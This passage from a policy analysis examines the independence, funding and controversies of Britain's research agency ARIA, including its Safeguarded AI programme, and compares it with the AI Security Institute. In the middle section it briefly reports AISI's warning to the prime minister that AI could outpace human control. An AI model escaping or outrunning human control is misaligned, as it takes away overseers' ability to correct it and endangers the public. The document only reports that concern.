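Clifford, ARIA's chair, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. It was Burnham's first big decision about science as prime minister, and his ministers had the legal power to remove Clifford for criticising it, but Clifford was still chair in the autumn. This is weak evidence that ARIA's leaders can disagree with ministers in public. However, Hogarth did much the same without a statute to protect his organisation, so it may just show that British governments tolerate complaints about departmental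 reorganisations.

Work on Safeguarded AI continued. Fisher published a note on changes to ARIA's research areas on 3 August, two weeks after Burnham took office. The new ministers probably had too little time to influence those changes. ARIA reopened the programme's cybersecurity call on 4 September. A sponsor that wanted to stop the programme would have had good reason to object before ARIA signed new contracts.

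Burnham's government has said much less about ARIA than about AISI. Burnham set out his plans for AI in November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), mentions AISI repeatedly but never mentions ARIA.

### A safety institute without a statute

AISI is the natural comparison for Safeguarded AI. Sunak's government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within DSIT, to test advanced AI models and study their risks. It has no Act of its own, so ministers can rename it, move it or change its remit without Parliament's approval.

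The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in what DSIT (2025) called a "reset". Ten days later, Kyle, then the technology secretary, told MPs in a written statement that the government's hopes for AI and economic growth depended on reducing AI's risks (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He also linked the institute to national security and protection from crime.

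TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* pointed out that "safety" had covered more than "security" does, including chatbot misinformation and AI's effects on society. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change" but also promised a "renewed focus", and the two claims are hard to reconcile fully.

Kyle's assurance has held up better than AISI's new name suggested. Four months later, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* still described AISI as studying the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI and ways to reduce its risks. In November 2026, AISI warned Burnham mainly about people losing control of AI, a central worry of AI safety researchers.

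AISI's position in government has been less stable. In June 2025 the law firm Osborne Clarke reported in *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) that AISI was separating from government to become an arm's-length body. Civil Service World called it a DSIT directorate the same month, and no official confirmation of a separation is publicly known. Thirteen months later Burnham moved AISI into the Cabinet Office, next to his own office, reversing any plan there had been to give it more distance from government.

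### What AISI gets from being close

AISI has done well financially. The 2025 spending review gave it £240m, which is £60m a year if spread over four years. That matches a November 2026 Associated Press report, carried by WSOC-TV as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, which said the American equivalent receives about $10m a year, an eighth of AISI's budget. This implies about $80m (£60m) a year for AISI. Safeguarded AI gets about £17m a year.

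The gap then grew when the government's autumn AI package, announced on 24 October in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), included another £120m for AISI. This increased the £240m by half and is twice the whole budget of Safeguarded AI. techUK's *Budget Bytes* puts the package's total for AI security at over £415m, including £165m for protection against biological threats involving AI, and lists no items for ARIA.

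ARIA as a whole still has far more money than AISI, with a planned average of £305m a year up to 2030. But that has to fund research in many fields, from plants to brain implants. Within AI safety, ministers have given much more to AISI, which works directly for them, than to ARIA.

AISI also has influence that ARIA cannot match. At the end of November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and Burnham cited it to a parliamentary committee the next day. The letter warned that AI companies were getting closer to building new models without human involvement and that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors also said they were highly uncertain how far AI might outrun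 human control.

Burnham also said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek an international agreement on AI in 2027, and AISI will draft proposed standards for it. He offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies.

The letter's criticism of existing methods is similar to the one that led David Dalrymple to start Safeguarded AI. A prime minister persuaded by it might want to fund research on mathematical guarantees. But AISI can explain such research to him in person, while ARIA depends on someone else to mention it.

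AISI gives up some of its freedom in exchange for this influence. The Prime Minister's Office says that Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. The warning suited his plans for the G20. A prime minister who found a similar warning inconvenient could decline to ask, and the public might never see it, whereas ARIA can publish without being asked.

AISI's connection to the prime minister also depends heavily on a few people. Until September 2026 Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons. She remained as AISI's vice-chair and became a security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce. There is no reason to think Burnham forced her out,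 but AISI lost its chief technologist and its most direct link to the prime minister at the same time because of one person's circumstances.

### Law, goodwill or neglect?

ARIA and AISI both outlasted Sunak and Starmer and received more money, although AISI has no statute. This suggests that ARIA's statute was not the main reason it survived, but two cases cannot settle the question, especially since the organisations do different work. AISI tests the newest AI models and advises ministers on threats, so it is useful to almost any government within months. ARIA funds research that may not be useful for many years, so it may need legal protection more.

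The law's effect is easier to see in smaller changes. Ministers renamed AISI and announced a new focus for it in a press release. They could not have done this to ARIA, because its name is set in an Act that gives them no general power to direct its research. Burnham could also choose where in government to put AISI, but for ARIA he could choose only which department would sponsor it.

Yet Safeguarded AI has changed more than the work of AISI, which kept studying loss of control after it was renamed. ARIA's independence protected its right to redirect the programme, but not the programme's original aim.

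Political goodwill explains most of ARIA's record under successive governments. Sunak cared about AI safety, Starmer employed ARIA's chair as an adviser, and Burnham has made AI a priority for his G20 presidency. Neglect may also explain some of it, since Safeguarded AI is a small part of a small agency and many ministers may never have had a reason to form an opinion about it.

The best evidence against this explanation would be a minister's failed attempt to stop Safeguarded AI, but no such attempt is publicly known. The 2025 review of arm's-length bodies did threaten ARIA in principle, but it covered every such body in government and was unrelated to AI safety. A minister may have tried privately, but one who seriously wanted to end the programme could have cut ARIA's grant, and ministers increased it.

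The United States gives some idea of what a less sympathetic government might do. President Biden's administration set up an AI safety institute in 2023, also inside a government department. Donald Trump's administration removed "safety" from its name in 2025, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, with the $10m a year mentioned above. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. No British prime minister has made a similar statement since ARIA opened.

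## What happens when ARIA's choices become controversial?

ARIA has so far continued its most unpopular research, and no government has removed its exemption from freedom of information law. Controversy has done more damage to its leadership. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair since 2022, resigned in September 2026, days after announcing a job at the AI company Anthropic.

Safeguarded AI has drawn very little public opposition, so it reveals little about how ARIA copes with hostility. ARIA has had to defend itself much harder over its secrecy, its climate-cooling experiments and its payments to American firms.

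### The exemption from freedom of information law

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request information held by a public body, which must supply it unless it has a legal reason to refuse. The Act covers government departments and UKRI, but not ARIA. Ministers argued that answering requests would slow down a small agency that needed to move quickly.

Labour tried and failed to remove the exemption while Parliament was debating ARIA's bill. The Labour MP Dawn Butler said the secrecy should "raise alarm bells" after the scandal over the government's purchases of protective equipment during the pandemic. Kwasi Kwarteng, then the business secretary, replied that ARIA's governance arrangements were "very robust" and that MPs could examine its accounts.

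Labour has governed since July 2024 and is not known to have tried again. In spring 2025 the campaigning journalists at Democracy for Sale urged it to bring ARIA under the Act, which they said would take only "the stroke of a pen". They were roughly right, because ministers can add a body to the Act's list by order, probably without new legislation.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, raised the exemption when Clifford and Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, gave evidence in September 2025. She pointed out that DARPA, ARIA's American model, is subject to freedom of information law. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025) records Clifford's answer that ARIA would be worse if it were subject to the law "but way less transparent than it is today". That may be true, but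 the law would not stop ARIA from publishing anything it publishes now. Clifford was more convincing when he said a small agency should keep administrative work to a minimum.

ARIA does publish a lot voluntarily, as ARIA's *Reporting and policies* shows, and it cannot avoid some other kinds of scrutiny.

| Check on ARIA | What it covers | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office | Audits the accounts every year | Whether ARIA chose good research |
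| Annual report and corporate plan | Spending, senior pay, programmes and results | Results that ARIA prefers not to describe |
| Select committees | Question ARIA's leaders in public | Cannot stop a grant or dismiss anyone |
| Quarterly data | Planned purchases, contracts and payments | Rejected bids and the reasons for decisions |
| Register of interests | Outside jobs and business interests of board members, committee members and programme directors | Personal shareholdings, which they must disclose to ARIA but which it does not publish |
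| Environmental Information Regulations | Give anyone a right to request environmental information | Most of ARIA's other work, including Safeguarded AI |

Committees of both Houses of Parliament have questioned ARIA. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) (non-inquiry session)* (2024) records 26 questions put to Clifford and Gur ten months before the Commons hearing. The quarterly data are also fairly detailed. For example, the list of planned purchases in ARIA (2026) includes £5m for a partner in ARIA's AI hardware laboratory and £13.45m for a second round of funding on climate tipping points.

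ARIA's emails, internal advice and reasons for rejecting a bid are much harder to see. Someone looking for signs of ministerial pressure could ask the sponsor department for its letters to ARIA, because freedom of information law covers departments. But the department might refuse on legal grounds, and it would not have records of ARIA's internal discussions.

### Cooling the climate

Exploring Climate Cooling is a £56.8m programme on ways to cool the planet, mainly by reflecting more sunlight back into space. Scientists might, for example, release reflective particles high in the atmosphere or make clouds brighter. Mark Symes, the programme director, chose 21 teams, some of which planned small outdoor experiments. ARIA said the experiments would help show whether such methods could work and how dangerous they might be.

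News of the experiments in April 2025 caused an immediate row. Some scientists warned that cooling the planet artificially could disrupt rainfall. Many feared that research on it would distract governments from cutting emissions, according to Democracy for Sale. Campaigners at ETC Group complained that the experiments defied "agreed international moratoria and norms", and told Parliament that ARIA was using the British government's reputation to make outdoor geoengineering look legitimate. Geoengineering Monitor's *ARIA* (2026) also accused the experiments of breaching the moratoria, calling them a "direct contravention".

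"Direct contravention" is too strong. The moratorium comes from guidance that countries agreed in 2010 under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, which is not legally binding guidance and exempts small scientific studies in a controlled setting. But the open air is not obviously a controlled setting, and the campaigners may be right that one government's experiments would encourage others.

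Members of the public also worried about things that ARIA was not doing. ARIA keeps a log of Environmental Information Regulations requests that it thinks are of wider interest. Of the twenty it lists from August 2024 to January 2026, eighteen are about geoengineering or something the requester mistook for it. One person asked which Scottish airports the "cooling flights" were using, and others asked what ARIA was spraying over Stockport and Leigh. Another asked about ARIA's work with General Electric, apparently having misread "geoengineering" as "GE Engineering".

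Gur told MPs that ARIA had responded by putting the programme's proposals and contracts online, along with answers to every question it had received, so that people could see that nobody was releasing toxic chemicals. ARIA had also set up an independent committee of international experts to oversee the programme. The committee could see all the project information, reviewed every proposal ARIA intended to fund, and could raise concerns publicly at any time without permission.

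The committee could not stop a project. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked about this directly, and Gur said the limit was deliberate. He thought a committee with a veto would be conservative and go to "the lowest common denominator". The same applies to ARIA's own Ethics and Social Responsibility Committee, part of its board, which can only advise. (Gardner called it "the ESRC", but she did not mean the Economic and Social Research Council, which has the same initials.)

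Ministers did not attack the programme, although doing so would have pleased many people. At the hearing, Clifford thanked the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, for his "extremely robust defence of ARIA's independence". He called the episode a "crucial test for the mandate" and said that ARIA and the government had passed it, although it had been unpleasant for ARIA's staff. Clifford had good reason to flatter the minister who funded ARIA, but the programme's survival supports his account. Gardner believed ARIA had been forced to close a geoengineering project, but ARIA had a note added to the transcript saying that it had closed none and that the programme was still active. In January 2026, ARIA was still answering questions about planned outdoor work.

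This is better evidence that ARIA is insulated from political pressure than anything in the history of Safeguarded AI, which has almost the same budget but far fewer opponents. ARIA's legal independence probably helped, because Kyle could truthfully say that the choice of research was not his. But he could have put a condition on ARIA's grant or quietly asked the board to reconsider. The programme survived with the support of a minister who was willing to take some criticism for it, so we do not know what would happen under a minister who was not.

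### How MPs questioned ARIA's appetite for risk

The MPs at the September 2025 hearing were mostly friendly, and several worried more that ARIA would be too cautious than that it would fail. Gardner feared that three years was too short for radical research, since scientists might only just have got their equipment working when the money ran out. Gur answered that a successful programme could lead to a second or a third. Clifford added that a programme had failed if nobody except ARIA wanted to fund the work after three to five years. Gardner said this did not reassure her that ARIA differed from other funders with short-term projects.

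Adam Thompson, another MP, asked what had failed so far. Gur replied that the only real failure would be to notice a problem and not act on it, which largely avoided the question. Earlier in the hearing, he had given a better answer, describing how one programme director decided within six months to shut down two projects that were not what they had seemed. Clifford said he expected entire programmes to fail eventually. He said ARIA judged a programme by whether its success would justify the agency's existence even if everything else failed.

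Kit Malthouse, a Conservative former minister, suspected that civil servants were wincing at the thought of ARIA as "a big write-off", and asked whether it could request £100m, "no questions asked". Clifford said that ARIA had to explain what the money was for, but that nobody approved each request because ARIA had a single business case. Neither he nor Gur knew of any request to find savings when the Treasury had searched departments for them the year before. Clifford also said that the Act's explicit permission to take risks helped in dealings with the National Audit Office, and that ARIA had no appetite for financial risk, as opposed to scientific risk.

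Before he turned to the money, Malthouse had found that ARIA had no rule to stop a programme director from leaving to join an organisation they had funded. Gur said that ARIA was writing a policy, which he hoped to take to the board within about four weeks, and that he did not expect any directors to leave for at least 18 months. Malthouse pointed out that a director could decide to leave sooner.

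MPs also complained about where the money went. Steve Race said that more than half went to London and the south-east, and Gardner, whose constituency is in the West Midlands, said that her region got 0.8%. According to ARIA, London and the south-east received 40% of its research awards in 2025–26, but the East of England, which includes Cambridge, received a further 27.6%. The West Midlands' share had risen only to 1%. An MP whose region gets almost nothing has little reason to fight for ARIA's budget, even if ARIA can argue that it funds the best ideas wherever they are.

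The hearing was a fairly gentle test because ARIA had not yet had an expensive failure. MPs may be less tolerant when a specific project has failed at a known cost and a constituent is angry about it.

### Public money for American firms

On 3 May 2026 the Guardian reported that ARIA had given £23m to nine American technology companies and £29.4m to three American venture capital groups. It also reported £5.4m for an organisation called Venture Café to set up in Britain and £7m for another American firm to run a limited number of entrepreneurship courses. Two recipients had registered in Britain only days before they received more than £10m each. The economist Cecilia Rikap accused ARIA of using taxpayers' money to extend the power of the American technology industry.

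The two main figures add up to £52.4m, about a tenth of the value of the research agreements ARIA had in force in March 2026. ARIA's annual report neither confirms nor contradicts them. ARIA says that 14.6% of its research awards in 2025–26 went outside Britain, which is roughly £32m if the percentage applies to all £221m of that year's new agreements, but it divides this among sixteen countries without giving the American share. ARIA also counts awards by location, whereas the Guardian counted them by where a firm came from. An American company with a new London subsidiary might therefore count as American in the Guardian's figures and British in ARIA's.

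The recent registrations are less suspicious than they sound. Venture Café and some of the investors are "Activation Partners", organisations that ARIA pays to help researchers start companies, find staff or build prototypes. ARIA requires any partner without a British company to establish operations in Britain, so one would expect a registration just before a payment. ARIA also says that all the work it pays partners for takes place in Britain, and that it does not give them money to invest through their funds.

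ARIA's reply is weaker on value for money. Venture Café is more serious than its name suggests. It runs networking events for researchers, founders and investors, and more than 5,000 people came to its first 30, in London, Manchester and Edinburgh. If the £5.4m paid only for those events, it came to over £1,000 a head. But the money presumably covers later events too, and Venture Café hoped to attract 15,000 people in the following year. The courses sound like those run by Fifty Years, an American investor that has supported 86 scientists and engineers in Britain. If they are, the £7m works out at about £81,000 per person so far. Those participants had founded 26 companies, which had raised just over £7.5m in total.

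That is a respectable start, but ARIA does not say how many of those companies would have existed without the courses, and it is too early to know whether they will stay in Britain. Gur had told MPs that foreign applicants had to convince ARIA that their work would benefit the country, and that seven organisations had set up British subsidiaries. One of them, the American neurotechnology company Motif, came partly to work with a British firm. A subsidiary can bring jobs and expertise to Britain while most of its profits go abroad.

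Members of the House of Lords then applied pressure. In September, Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reported that Kathleen Fisher, Gur's successor, had said keeping science firms in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility". This is fair, because ARIA does not control taxes, visas or private investment. But it does choose its partners, and could have chosen more British ones.

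Ministers are not known to have placed new restrictions on grants to foreign firms, and ARIA continued to expand the scheme. It had opened a £100m call for up to ten more Activation Partners in April, and it announced five of them over the summer, after the Guardian's report.

### The chair's job at Anthropic

The next dispute about ARIA and an American company ended differently. On 2 September 2026 Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He planned to remain ARIA's chair. Two days later, in a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, Onwurah called the job "a global lobbying role" and said that keeping both posts would create "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

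She had a strong case. Much of ARIA's research is on AI or uses it, and Safeguarded AI increasingly relies on commercial models like Anthropic's. Although ARIA's chair does not choose grants, he learns about its plans before the public does and leads the board that oversees its work.

Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying that he did not want his Anthropic role to distract from ARIA's work. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that Onwurah still had questions. The science minister, Chris McDonald, answered some of them on 18 September. He said that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed in August that he could stay if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). The department had therefore accepted the arrangement for several weeks before it became public, and Clifford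 resigned four days later.

McDonald let Clifford remain until 6 November to allow an orderly handover. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. This was closer supervision than ARIA was used to, but it concerned Clifford's conflict of interest, not the choice of research.

The resignation still matters for ARIA's independence because it gave Andy Burnham's ministers the power to choose a new chair almost four years before Clifford's term was due to end in August 2030. They already had another board vacancy from May. Clifford left to take another job, which ARIA's law could not prevent, although it did stop ministers from abolishing the chair's post.

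### Does secrecy protect unpopular research?

Supporters of ARIA's freedoms can argue that secrecy and discretion encourage people to take risks. A programme director who expects their emails to appear in a newspaper may avoid writing down unusual ideas, or even considering them. Critics can reply that an agency that explains little and answers to few people will have few defenders when a grant looks bad.

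The climate programme supports the case for discretion, because a committee with a veto or a nervous minister with the power to give orders might well have stopped the outdoor experiments. It does not support secrecy, since the public has a clearer legal right to information about this programme than about the rest of ARIA's work, and ARIA defended it by publishing even more than the law required. That probably also made the programme easier for Kyle to defend, because he could point to the contracts.

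The dispute over American firms leads to a similar conclusion. ARIA's discretion let it hire the partners it wanted and keep hiring them after the criticism. Its limited disclosure did not prevent an embarrassing story, and ARIA had published no total for American firms that could confirm or correct the Guardian's. Clifford's private agreement with officials did not protect him once people knew about it.

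It is hard to find a controversial project that the exemption has saved. It must save ARIA some work, but probably not much. The log of environmental requests contains twenty entries over about eighteen months, and ARIA had 86 staff by March 2026. The full Act would bring more requests, some of them time-consuming, but other small public bodies manage. The exemption also gives critics an easy reason to distrust everything else ARIA says. One person who wrote in about climate cooling asked why an agency that claimed to respect transparency was exempt from the law.

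The critics are also right that ARIA has few defenders, though it has not yet needed many. One minister was enough to protect the climate programme. Ministers might be less willing to defend Safeguarded AI, because its work is difficult to explain and its benefits are years away. If hackers broke into software that an ARIA team had verified, somebody outside the agency would have to explain why the research had still been worth funding. ARIA could make that easier by publishing the objections it received to each programme, and its reasons for going ahead, before anything goes wrong.
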